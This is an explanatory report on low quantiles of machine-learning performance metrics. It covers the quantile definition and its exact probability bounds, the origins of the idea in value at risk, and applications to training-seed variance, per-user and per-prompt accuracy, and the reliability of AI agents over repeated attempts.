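# Low Quantiles of Performance Metrics: Measuring How Often and How Badly Machine Learning Models Fall Short

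## What a low quantile of performance is and why it is reported

A low quantile of performance summarises how a machine learning model performs at the low end of its results. If the 10% quantile of a classifier's accuracy is 0.80, then roughly one result in ten is 0.80 or lower. Researchers report low quantiles beside the average, and sometimes in place of it, when the harm from a poor result outweighs the benefit of a good one, or when the people who get the poor results don't benefit from other people's good ones. A quantile is also called a percentile (the 10% quantile is the 10th percentile), and finance has long used a version for losses, called value at risk.

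### Scores, units and their distribution

A performance metric turns a model's results into a number, called the score. Accuracy, the share of answers the model gets right, is a familiar example. In this report, higher scores are better. Some sources use losses or errors instead, for which lower is better, so a high quantile of the loss or error corresponds to a low quantile of the score.

A unit is whatever receives one score, such as a training run, a user, a prompt wording, a task or a single attempt. The choice of unit matters because a model whose overall accuracy barely changes from one training run to the next can still do badly for one user in ten.

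Training runs are the least obvious unit, but repeating the same method on the same data usually gives a different result. Training a neural network starts from random values for its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), takes the data in random order, and often distorts the training images at random to make a limited supply go further. A computer draws these choices from random number generators, each of which starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same random choices, and a different seed gives a new run of the same method. Controlling the randomness can take more than setting one seed. Lehmann and Paromau (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, trained models for image classification and for predicting a physical quantity about 500 to 1,000 times per setting. They had to control seven generators and force the software to use deterministic algorithms, since some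 operations can vary with the hardware.

The scores of all the units together form a distribution. One way to describe it is to pick a score t and ask what share of the units score t or less. That share is F(t), the cumulative distribution function:

$$F(t) = \text{share of units with score} \le t$$

As t goes up, F(t) rises from 0 to 1 and never falls. A quantile turns the question around. It starts from a share u, say 10%, and asks for the score at which F first reaches that share:

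$$q(u) = \text{the smallest } t \text{ for which } F(t) \ge u$$

A quantile is "low" when u is small, such as 10%, 5% or 1%. In a list of scores sorted from lowest to highest, the quantile is the first score at which the count from the bottom is at least a share u of the list. With 20 scores and u = 10%, that is the second-lowest score.

### Two models with the same mean

An invented example shows the main reason to report a low quantile. Suppose someone trains two models 20 times each, with a new seed every time, and each model's 20 runs make up its whole distribution. Model A scores 0.85, 0.86, 0.87, 0.88 and 0.89, four times each. Model B scores 0.90 in 18 runs and 0.60 in the other two. Both have a mean of exactly 0.87.

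| Score t | F(t) for model A | F(t) for model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.89 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

For A, F is zero below 0.85, jumps to 0.20 at 0.85, and rises in even steps to 1 at 0.89. For B, F jumps from zero to 0.10 at 0.60, stays flat because B has no scores between 0.60 and 0.90, and jumps to 1 at 0.90. The 10% quantile is the first score at which F reaches or exceeds 0.10. It is 0.85 for A, where F jumps to 0.20, and 0.60 for B, where F is exactly 0.10.

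Software does not always follow this definition. Lehmann and Paromau note that the default quantile functions in NumPy, the usual numerical library for Python, and in the statistical language R interpolate between neighbouring scores. For B's 20 runs, those defaults return 0.87 (again the author's own calculation), which no run scored and which happens to equal the mean. Reproducing the example on a computer requires the version without interpolation.

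The mean cannot separate A from B because it depends only on the total of the scores. B's two bad runs each fall 0.27 below the mean and its 18 good runs each exceed it by 0.03, so the differences cancel. Somebody who plans to train the model once and use the result would want to know that B has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 0.60, which the mean does not show.

The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance of the scores from their mean, is a bit more informative. It is about 0.014 for A and 0.09 for B, so a reader would suspect that B is less steady. But the standard deviation does not distinguish a few terrible runs from a broad, harmless spread. A model C that scores 0.78 in ten runs and 0.96 in the other ten also has a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.09. B and C are therefore identical on the two statistics that most papers report, but their 10% quantiles are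 0.60 and 0.78.

If scores followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), the mean and standard deviation would determine every quantile, and the 10% quantile would be about 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. For B that formula gives roughly 0.75, which is far from any score that B produced. The formula is accurate only when scores are close to normally distributed, and for some kinds of training they are not. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point out that the distribution of performance during training often has two peaks, one near the starting level and one near the level that successful training eventually reaches. They consider variance and standard deviation inappropriate for such data, of which model B's scores are an extreme case.

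Chan and colleagues prefer to measure spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, because a few odd values cannot distort it. For the same reason, it misses B's failures. B's 25th and 75th percentiles are both 0.90, so its interquartile range is zero, against 0.02 for A, which makes B appear more consistent. Because the interquartile range excludes the tails, they pair it with a separate measure of the lower tail.

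Real differences tend to be less dramatic. In one image-classification experiment by Lehmann and Paromau, the task was to recognise characters from *The Simpsons*. One set of runs varied the seed of an automated search for good training settings, and another varied the seed of the random image distortions. The mean accuracies were 0.874 and 0.872, which most people would call a tie. The confidence intervals for the 10% quantiles were 0.870 to 0.873 for the search and 0.860 to 0.868 for the distortions, and they do not overlap. A confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value at a stated rate, such as in about 90% of samples. The low quantiles therefore show a difference that the means did not, but it is small, since even the far ends of the two intervals are only 1.3 percentage points apart. The comparison is also between two sources of chance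 in training, not two rival models.

### Where the practice comes from

Finance used low quantiles before machine learning did, because a securities firm needs enough capital to survive a bad stretch, and its average profit doesn't show how much that is. Holton (2002), in *History of Value-at-Risk*, traces the idea back to capital requirements that the New York Stock Exchange imposed on its members as early as 1922. A recognisable quantile appears in 1980, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission used a statistical analysis of past returns to reset the percentages that firms had to deduct from the value of their holdings when counting their capital. The deductions were meant to cover, with 95% confidence, the losses a troubled firm might suffer over the 30 days that the regulator assumed a liquidation would take. Holton calls this a rudimentary value-at-risk measure, though his definition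 of the term is broad enough to include the standard deviation as well.

By the mid-1990s, value-at-risk usually meant a percentile of losses. Hendricks (1996), in *Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data*, describes the 99th percentile measure as the loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time over a chosen period, often a single day. Practitioners mostly used percentiles between the 95th and the 99th. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, had just endorsed such models for calculating capital, and J.P. Morgan was distributing a database, RiskMetrics, for use in them. Many of these models assumed a normal distribution and treated every percentile as a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. But Hendricks cites a large body of evidence that extreme daily moves in market prices, especially exchange rates, are more common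 than the normal distribution predicts.

The largest losses are the lowest scores, so a high quantile of loss corresponds to a low quantile of score, though the conventions for computing the two can differ by one observation. From 500 days of past results, Hendricks takes the sixth-largest loss as the 99th percentile, so that exactly five losses (1% of 500) exceed it. If gains on the same days are the scores, the definition of q(u) gives the fifth-lowest score as the 1% quantile. This difference hardly matters with 500 results but can matter a lot with 20.

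Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) apply value at risk to predictive models in *Quantile Risk Control*, using the loss on each prediction instead of an investor's loss. They argue that earlier guarantees mostly covered the expected loss, which is not enough where the distribution of errors matters. They describe value at risk as the largest loss in the population after a chosen share is set aside as outliers. This description is accurate but slightly uncomfortable, because in medicine or lending the "outliers" are the people the model serves worst.

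Machine learning also arrived at low quantiles through federated learning, in which many devices, such as phones, jointly train one model while each keeps its own data. Here the unit is a device or its owner. The usual training objective is a weighted average of the devices' losses, often with more weight for devices that hold more data, so the model can do badly on a device with few and unusual examples while the average barely changes. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) changed the objective to give extra weight to devices with high losses. On data from a network of vehicle sensors, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing 10% of devices from 43.0% to 69.9%, while average accuracy rose only from 87.3% to 87.7% and accuracy on the best 10% fell from 95.7% to 94.0%. The figures for the worst and best 10% describe groups of devices and so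 are not quite quantiles, but they show that the average can hide a large change in performance on the worst devices.

*LEAF* (Caldas, Duddu and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark for federated learning, includes performance at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles across devices among its metrics. One demonstration treated each Twitter user as a device and varied the minimum number of tweets a user needed to be included. Including users with as few as three tweets lowered the median accuracy only slightly but lowered the 25th percentile dramatically. Even the median, which is itself a quantile, can therefore be too high in the distribution to show a large drop in accuracy among the worst-served users.

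Sometimes even the 25th percentile is too high to reveal a difference. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) reports accuracy at five percentiles for devices that took part in training and devices that did not. On one dataset of handwritten digits, both groups have 100% accuracy at the 25th percentile and above. At the 5th percentile, accuracy is still 100% for the participating devices but 91.7% for the others.

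The practice then spread to benchmarks unrelated to phones. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on data unlike their training data, includes a task of predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews. It ranks models on this task by accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, a choice the paper credits to the federated learning literature. A standard model averaged 71.9% accuracy on reviewers who were not in its training data, but only 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%, a wider spread than chance alone would produce.

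Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good outcomes, began measuring the lower tail because their results were hard to reproduce. Performance can vary with the random seed alone. Chan and colleagues proposed measuring reliability within a training run, across runs, and across repeated trials of a finished system. They took their terms from finance, and their "value at risk" is a low quantile of performance. They recommend reporting the tail mean, which is the average of the scores at or below that quantile. When they ranked common algorithms on simulated control tasks and on 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

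Low quantiles can also be used to set requirements. Lehmann and Paromau suggest that in medicine, banking or the justice system, the people responsible should set minimum performance levels before testing and then check whether the results meet them. In the notation above, they would choose the least acceptable score t and require the 10% quantile to be at least t. With t = 0.80, model A passes and model B fails, although both would have passed a requirement on the mean.

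## What the number says about the share of results below a threshold

Model B fails the requirement that the 10% quantile be at least 0.80. But only two of its 20 runs, exactly 10%, score below 0.80, so B meets a requirement that at most 10% of runs score below 0.80. The two requirements usually give the same result, and explaining why they differ for B requires an exact definition of a quantile.

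### The exact reading

Let X be the score of a random unit, so that P(X ≤ t), the probability of a score of t or less, is the same thing as F(t). For any share u between 0 and 1, the quantile satisfies

$$P(X < q(u)) \;\le\; u \;\le\; P(X \le q(u))$$

At most a share u of the units score below the quantile, and at least a share u score at or below it.

Both halves follow from the definition of q(u) as the smallest score at which F is at least u. At that score, P(X ≤ q(u)) is therefore at least u, which is the right-hand half. For the left-hand half, P(X ≤ t) is less than u at any score t below q(u). As t increases towards q(u), P(X ≤ t) approaches P(X < q(u)), so P(X < q(u)) is at most u.

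At u = 10%, none of model B's results are below 0.60, and 10% are at or below it. Model A's 10% quantile is 0.85. None of its results are below 0.85, and 20% are at or below it.

The LibreTexts chapter *Distribution and Quantile Functions* defines a quantile as any number that satisfies both halves of the inequality, then proves that q(u) is the smallest such number. B's F equals 0.10 between 0.60 and 0.90, so every number from 0.60 to 0.90 is a 10% quantile of B under this broader definition. That includes the 0.87 that NumPy and R return by default, since 10% of B's runs score below it.

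If scores are continuous, meaning that no single value has any probability of its own, then P(X < q(u)) and P(X ≤ q(u)) both equal u, so exactly 10% of units score below the 10% quantile. *An ordering for the strength of functional dependence* (2025) lists a weaker condition among standard properties of quantiles: both probabilities equal u exactly when F does not jump at q(u). According to a lemma in *A necessary and sufficient condition for convergence in distribution* (2025), P(X ≤ q(u)) equals u even where F jumps, whenever u is one of the values that F takes, as 0.10 is for model B.

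Real accuracies always tie to some extent, because a test set of n examples allows only n + 1 different accuracies. The steps between them are 0.0001 with 10,000 test images, which is too small to matter, but 0.1 with ten examples per user, which matters a lot. The following example uses an invented set of 100 users, each with ten labelled messages.

| Accuracy | Number of users | F |
|---|---|---|
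| 0.6 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 35 | 1 |

The 10% quantile is 0.8, with 8% of users below 0.8 and 25% at or below it. The share of users who get 0.8 or worse is therefore two and a half times what a reader would conclude by taking the quantile to mean one user in ten. Because 0.8 is also the quantile for every share above 8% and up to 25%, the label "10%" suggests more precision than the scores have.

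Ties at the top of the scale need the same care. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* reports a 5th-percentile accuracy of 100% for the devices that took part in training. The left-hand half implies that the model made one or more mistakes on at most 5% of those devices. The right-hand half implies only that at least 5% of them scored 100% or less, which is true of every model.

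### "At least" or "at most"

People who set requirements want to limit how often results are bad, so they need the left-hand half. Lehmann and Paromau use it in the introduction to the May 2026 version of their paper, where they explain the 25% quantile of accuracy as a level that accuracy falls below in only 25% of cases. Their formal definition, however, uses only the right-hand half, and they word it as accuracy being below the quantile in at least 25% of cases. They note that one would prefer "at most" here, and they get it by flipping the sign of the scores and working with the opposite quantile.

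With u = 0.25, P(X < q(u)) ≤ u means that at most 25% of cases fall below the 25% quantile, so the flip isn't necessary. The "at least" wording is slightly inaccurate because the right-hand half also counts cases exactly at the quantile. For example, Model B has no runs below its 10% quantile.

There is a slip in the algebra too. From P(X ≤ q(u)) ≥ u, Lehmann and Paromau conclude that P(X > q(u)) < 1 − u. But the two probabilities add up to 1, so

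$$P(X > q(u)) = 1 - P(X \le q(u)) \le 1 - u$$

and the last sign has to be ≤. In model B exactly 90% of runs score above 0.60, and not less than 90%. The strict version also fails for every continuous distribution, which is the case that Lehmann and Paromau assume throughout. So when they say that a model's error exceeds its 90% quantile in less than 10% of cases, the correct wording is "at most 10%".

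I don't think this damages their results, since with continuous scores the share below the quantile is exactly u, so "at least" and "at most" are both true. Such mistakes are not unusual. Embrechts and Hofert (2013), in *A note on generalized inverses*, set out the properties of functions like q(u) because they had found statements in the literature that were "too restrictive or even incorrect".

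Flipping the sign changes the answer when F is flat at a height of exactly u. The 90% quantile of B's negated scores is −0.90, which becomes 0.90 after flipping back. This is the largest of B's 10% quantiles, whereas q(u) is the smallest. At most 10% of runs score below either value, but the statement is much stronger for 0.90. The sixth-largest loss and the fifth-lowest gain in Hendricks's 500 days differ for the same reason, but those neighbouring values are close together.

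### Fixing the share or fixing the threshold

LibreTexts proves how q(u), which starts from a share, and F(t), which starts from a score, are linked:

$$q(u) \le t \quad \text{exactly when} \quad u \le F(t)$$

The quantile q(u) is the smallest score at which F is at least u. So if F(t) is at least u, q(u) is at most t. Conversely, F(q(u)) is at least u and F never decreases, so if q(u) is at most t, F(t) is at least u.

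Choosing the share makes sense when nobody has decided what score is good enough. *WILDS* can rank models by accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile without setting a minimum acceptable accuracy. Once someone has set a minimum, counting the units that fall below it is more direct.

Suppose the requirement is that accuracy drops below 90% with probability at most 10%. Then t = 0.90, and a model passes if P(X < 0.90) is at most 0.10. For model B this probability is exactly 0.10, so B just passes. For model A it is 1, because A's best run scores 0.89, so A fails. Yet the 10% quantile is 0.85 for A and 0.60 for B, so a buyer who can accept 0.85 but not 0.60 should still choose A. The requirement doesn't reflect that preference, and a quantile table would not show that A never reaches 0.90.

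The share of results that fall short of t is P(X < t), which is F(t) minus the share scoring exactly t. For model B, F(0.90) is 1 because it includes the 18 runs that score exactly 0.90, which are acceptable. For continuous scores, P(X < t) and F(t) are equal.

The quantile can be used to check such a requirement. If q(u) is at least t, then at most a share u of units score below t, so a model that passes the quantile check always meets the requirement. A model can meet the requirement and still fail the check when exactly a share u score below t, because in a finite list of scores q(u) ≥ t holds only if *fewer* than a share u do. With 20 runs and u = 10%, the quantile check allows one bad run, while "at most 10%" allows two, which is why the two requirements gave different results for B at 0.80. The quantile check also gives little idea of how far a model exceeds the allowed share. If the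 10% quantile is 0.89, the share of runs below 0.90 could be 11% or nearly 100%.

Reinforcement learning researchers often plot the whole curve, which allows both readings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends plotting the fraction of runs above each score, which is 1 − F(t). One advantage is that a single run with an extremely high score can move the curve at any point by no more than its share of all runs. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) draws a similar curve over 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks, but counts the tasks on which a method scores *at least* each value. The difference matters at the right-hand end of the curve, where a score of 1 means matching the best result by any method. No method can score above 1, so a curve that counted only scores strictly above each value would be zero there for every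 method. For model B, 0% of results are above 0.90, but 90% are at least 0.90.

### Requirements in law and engineering

Engineers who run large online services usually keep the threshold fixed and track how the share of results that meet it changes over time. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a guide to setting reliability targets, generally recommends measuring service as the number of good events divided by the total number of events. One of its examples is the share of calls that finish successfully in under 100 milliseconds.

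The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) does the same with legal force. It covers sensors that track a diabetic patient's blood sugar and can send the readings to an automatic insulin pump. For adult readings between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, the manufacturer must calculate the percentage within 15% of a laboratory measurement, and the lower 95% confidence bound on that percentage must exceed 70%. This bound is a cautious estimate that the true percentage should exceed in about 95% of studies. The bound on the percentage of readings within 40% of the laboratory measurement must exceed 99%.

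If the score is the negative of the relative error, so that higher is better, these are two thresholds on one distribution. Nearly 30% of readings may score below −15%, but fewer than 1% may score below −40%. A single quantile could not express both limits. The order also contains rules that allow no exceptions. For example, when the sensor reads below 70, no laboratory value may be above 180, and one such case is enough to fail, no matter how many other readings are good.

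The EU's AI Act requires developers to test high-risk AI systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose, according to the July 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The article gives no figures and doesn't define "probabilistic threshold". One natural reading is a minimum acceptable score together with a maximum probability of falling below it, though others are possible.

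Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, found no numerical level in the Act's separate requirement for "an appropriate level of accuracy" either. They expect the technical standard on accuracy that European standards bodies are drafting to deal mostly with procedure and leave the hard choices to developers. One open question they list is how much of the range of measured values should lie above the acceptance threshold. That range comes from testing a model on different plausible test sets, so the unit would be a test set and the answer would be a value of 1 − u.

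They also argue that the threshold depends on what the system is for. A program that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients would have to outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to perform as well. Choosing t and u requires a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, and how often. Once they are chosen, statistics can be used to check whether a system meets the requirement.

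### When each unit simply passes or fails

Many evaluations give each attempt a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose an attempt fails with probability p. Then F jumps to p at a score of 0, stays flat, and jumps to 1 at a score of 1, so

$$q(u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \ge u \\ 1 & \text{if } p < u \end{cases}$$

When each attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, the 10% quantile is 1 for a system that fails once in a thousand attempts and also for one that fails 9% of the time. It is 0 whether a system fails 11% or 90% of the time. The quantile shows only whether the failure rate has reached 10%, so it is better to publish the failure rate itself, which is P(X < 1), the share of attempts below a threshold of 1.

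Averaging several attempts at each task produces scores between 0 and 1, which makes the quantile informative again. However, it then describes how average scores vary across tasks and no longer directly measures the results of single attempts.

### What the quantile leaves open

A quantile is calculated from the scores alone, without regard to which user each score came from. Two versions of a model can have the same 10% quantile across users even though entirely different people fall below it. The quantile can also be the same whether the same tenth of users get poor results every month or a different tenth do each time, although that difference matters. The quantile also doesn't depend on how far below it the worst results fall. If one of B's two bad runs had scored 0, its 10% quantile would still be 0.60.

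A quantile also doesn't fix how many bad results will turn up in a particular batch. Suppose someone trains model B another 50 times, and each new run independently has a 10% chance of scoring 0.60. The number of bad runs, K, then follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(K = k) = \binom{50}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{50-k}$$

The average is 5 and the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 2.1. The author calculated the probabilities below.

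| Bad runs out of 50 | Probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5% |
| exactly 5 | 18% |
| 2 to 9 | 94% |
| 6 or more | 38% |
| 10 or more | 2.5% |

A customer who hears that 10% of runs are bad and expects no more than five bad runs in 50 will be wrong more than a third of the time, even if the 10% is accurate. The share of bad runs varies less in larger batches. With 5,000 runs, the average number of bad runs is 500 and the standard deviation is about 21, so the share will nearly always be between 9% and 11%.

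All of this assumes the runs are independent. If they share a cause of failure, such as a corrupted data file that every run in the batch reads, bad results occur together and their number varies more from batch to batch. In the extreme case, all 50 runs in a batch are bad with 10% probability and none are bad otherwise, yet the 10% quantile is the same as before.

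## Which runs or cases the quantile describes

Each of model B's 20 scores came from a separate training run. If the same 20 scores had come from 20 users of one trained model, the 10% quantile would still be 0.60, but two of the users would get poor results for as long as the model stayed in use, and the other 18 would be unaffected. A statement such as "the 10% quantile of accuracy is 0.60" is therefore incomplete unless it names the unit that each score describes, such as a training run or a user. The unit determines what varies between scores, what stays the same, and who gets the bad results.

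| Unit | What varies | What stays the same | Who gets the low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | random choices during training | method, training data and test set | everyone who uses a model from a bad run |
| User or site | whose data the model handles | the trained model | the same people or places each time |
| Prompt wording | phrasing and layout of the request | the model and the questions | people whose phrasing doesn't suit the model |
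| Task | the job to be done | the system and its tools | people whose work consists of the hard tasks |
| Attempt at one task | chance events during the attempt | the task and its starting conditions | whoever makes an unlucky attempt |

### Training runs

An early demonstration of how much seeds can matter used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers usually adapted BERT to a task with a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning. McCoy, Min and Linzen (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019) fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

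On new MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, so every quantile across these runs falls within that 1.2-point range. McCoy and colleagues then tested the same models on HANS, a test set that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. This fails when the subject and object swap places ("the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"). On these swapped pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. Across all pairs for which the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

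A 10% quantile of the MNLI scores would be accurate, but it would not reveal the problem with the swapped sentences. The test set stays the same, so the quantile applies only to it.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that training can reach many solutions that fit the training data equally well, and that which one a run reaches is down to chance. A later analysis, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes two groups among the 100 models. One group uses sentence structure and does relatively well on the word-overlap pairs, while the other largely ignores word order and does badly on them. When runs fall into groups like these, a low quantile depends heavily on the share of runs in the bad group.

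Models can also score consistently across runs and still all fail on the same examples. Of the 9,815 MNLI pairs, all 100 models got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. Another training run would probably not help a user whose sentence pairs resemble those 526.

The test set can also make runs look more different than they are. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation across runs of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on the whole population of examples behind it. Most of the spread therefore came from which examples happened to be in the test set, and a low quantile of the smaller model's test scores would exaggerate the risk of a bad run. For the larger model,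 the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs really did differ in quality.

### Users and sites

Amazon-WILDS, the star-rating task in *WILDS*, uses the reviewer as its unit. The standard model was trained on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people and tested on 75 reviews from each of 1,334 other people. (A summary table in the appendix lists 662 reviewers for this test, but its rows for the different test sets appear to be mixed up.) Average accuracy was 71.9%. For the reviewer at the 10th percentile, who is 134th from the bottom, it was 53.8%.

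Some of this gap would appear even if the model were equally good for everyone, because accuracy measured on 75 reviews varies by chance. *WILDS* calculates that chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, so most of the 18-point gap must have another cause. The gap was nearly as wide for people whose other reviews were in the training data, with a 10th percentile of 57.3% and an average of 74.7%, so unfamiliar reviewers are not the main cause. Some people may write reviews that give little clue to their star rating, but *WILDS* does not establish how much of the gap this explains. Four alternative training methods, including some that aim for more even performance across groups, did slightly worse at the 10th percentile, with 52.0% to 53.3%.

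*WILDS* seems to find the 10th percentile across reviewers within each training run and then average it over the runs. A reviewer with 75 reviews cannot have an accuracy of 53.8% in a single run, since 40 correct predictions give 53.3% and 41 give 54.7%. If the reviewer at the 10th percentile had 40, 40 and 41 correct predictions in three runs, the average would be 53.8% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which matches the published figures (the author's own calculation). Averaging each reviewer's accuracy over the runs first could give a different 10th percentile.

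The quantile also depends on who is in the sample. Reviewers needed at least 150 reviews after filtering to be eligible, so the 10th percentile describes prolific reviewers. The model may do better or worse on someone who has written three reviews, but the benchmark can't show which because it excludes such people. In the Twitter example in *LEAF*, including people with very few tweets sharply lowered the 25th percentile, which is a reason not to assume that the model does better on people with few reviews.

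Each person also counts once in this quantile, no matter how much they use the system. Suppose one user in ten gets poor results and therefore rarely uses the product. Those users might account for only 1% of requests. A 10% quantile across users would include them, but a 10% quantile across requests could miss them. A company should count users if it wants to know how many customers it is failing, but requests are the better unit for planning how many complaints its support staff will handle.

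### Prompt wordings

The wording of a question can change whether a language model answers it correctly. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt template as the unit. A template is a fixed wording and layout with a gap where each question goes. Its score is the share of questions the model answers correctly with that template, and the quantile across templates has the same definition as q(u).

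Calculating such a quantile directly is expensive. Their main test used MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with 100 templates, which comes to about 1.4 million answers for each model. Their method, PromptEval, asks for a small fraction of those answers and estimates the rest. It first picks combinations of template and question so that each template and each question appears about equally often. It then fits a model from educational testing to the results. In its simplest version, every template i has a number θᵢ for how well it works and every question j has a number βⱼ for how hard it is:

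$$P(\text{correct answer to question } j \text{ with template } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The fitted model gives a probability for each missing answer. PromptEval combines these probabilities with the real answers to estimate a score for every template, then computes the quantiles of those scores. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text, so that the estimate for one template can draw on data from similar ones. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the quantiles across 100 templates using about as many answers as it takes to test two templates in full. Estimating low and high quantiles generally required more answers than estimating the median.

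Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95% quantile as what an expert in writing prompts could achieve, and the 5% quantile as the low end for a user who isn't familiar with prompt writing. Their data don't fully support the second reading. For MMLU, they generated the templates with a procedure that changes features such as dashes and colons. A beginner is more likely to leave out something important or ask an ambiguous question, and changing punctuation doesn't reproduce those mistakes. The 5% quantile describes 5% of the templates on the list, so it describes inexperienced users only if their wordings resemble those on the list. Maia Polo and colleagues name the choice of prompts as an open question.

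A wording can also get a low score because of how the answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 templates and found that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring. A scoring program that looks for one exact phrase rejects correct answers phrased differently, and some templates produce such answers more often. When another language model judged the answers, the differences between templates shrank substantially.

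A language model used as the judge also needs a prompt, and the wording of that prompt can affect the results. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of its judging instructions and had it compare four models of similar ability. The ranking of the four changed in 36% of the versions. A report of a quantile across prompt wordings should therefore describe how the answers were marked, including the judge's instructions if a language model marked them.

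### Tasks and repeated attempts

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example to change a booking or process a refund. It can complete a task on one attempt and fail it on another. The unit of measurement can therefore be either the task or the single attempt, and the two are easy to confuse because both produce success rates.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate variation between attempts from variation across tasks by giving each task its own probability ρ that a single attempt succeeds. They define F(t) as the share of tasks for which ρ is at most t, and F determines the quantile across tasks. In their example, 75% of the work is a task on which the agent succeeds with probability 0.2, and 25% is a task on which it succeeds with probability 0.8. The average success rate is 0.35.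 The 10% quantile across tasks is 0.2, as is every other quantile up to 75%.

For repeated attempts at one task, each score is 0 or 1 and a quantile is nearly useless, so researchers use other measures. The probability that k attempts all succeed has the name pass^k. Milletarì and Kundu credit it to Yao and colleagues, who published the agent benchmark τ-bench in 2024. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) sets out,

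$$\text{pass}^k = p^k$$

With p = 0.9, the agent completes five attempts in a row with probability 0.59 and 20 in a row with probability 0.12, so pass^k falls as k grows. The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It equals the ordinary success rate when k = 1 and rises with more retries.

Benchmarks usually average pass^k over many tasks, so the average depends on how success varies between tasks as well as between attempts. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 language models on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks such as refunds, insurance claims and software access requests. Each model tried every task 20 times. Every attempt at a task began with the same request and database contents, and a simulated customer answered the model's questions. A program then checked whether the right records, and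 only those, had changed.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.50% of attempts and had a pass^20 of 47.53%. The gap was much larger for Kimi-K3, which had 57.37% and 17.60% respectively. If Claude Opus 5 had the same success probability of 0.665 on every task, its pass^20 would be about 0.03% (the author's calculation). The actual figure is much higher because the model is dependable on nearly half the tasks, while on the others, where it failed at least once, it succeeded in only about 36% of attempts (also the author's calculation).

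These results can be translated into the F of the observed success rates. With 20 attempts per task, each rate is a multiple of 0.05. A task counts towards pass@20 if its rate is above 0, and towards pass^20 only if its rate is 1. Therefore

$$\text{pass@20} = 1 - F(0), \qquad \text{pass}^{20} = 1 - F(0.95)$$

Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, had a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass^20 of 10.93%. F(0) is then about 0.107, so the 10% quantile of its success rates across tasks is 0. It completed 51.70% of attempts overall but failed all 20 attempts on more than a tenth of the tasks. For Claude Opus 5, F(0.95) is about 0.52, so the median task had at least one failure.

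The same translation works for *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which describes Agent S3 with GPT-5, an agent that operates a computer through its ordinary screen interface. In ten attempts at each task, the agent succeeded every time on about 36% of tasks, on only some attempts on about 42%, and never on about 22%. The 10% quantile of per-task success rates is therefore again 0.

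A person whose task falls in that 42% can try again if they notice the failure, but they may not notice it. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts on Thinkingbox ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. Trying again is unlikely to help someone whose task falls in the 22%.

An agent can therefore be consistent between attempts and still have a poor low quantile across tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as whether an agent consistently succeeds *or fails* on repeated attempts at the same task. An agent that fails the same fifth of its tasks every time is perfectly consistent by this definition, but its 10% quantile across tasks is 0.

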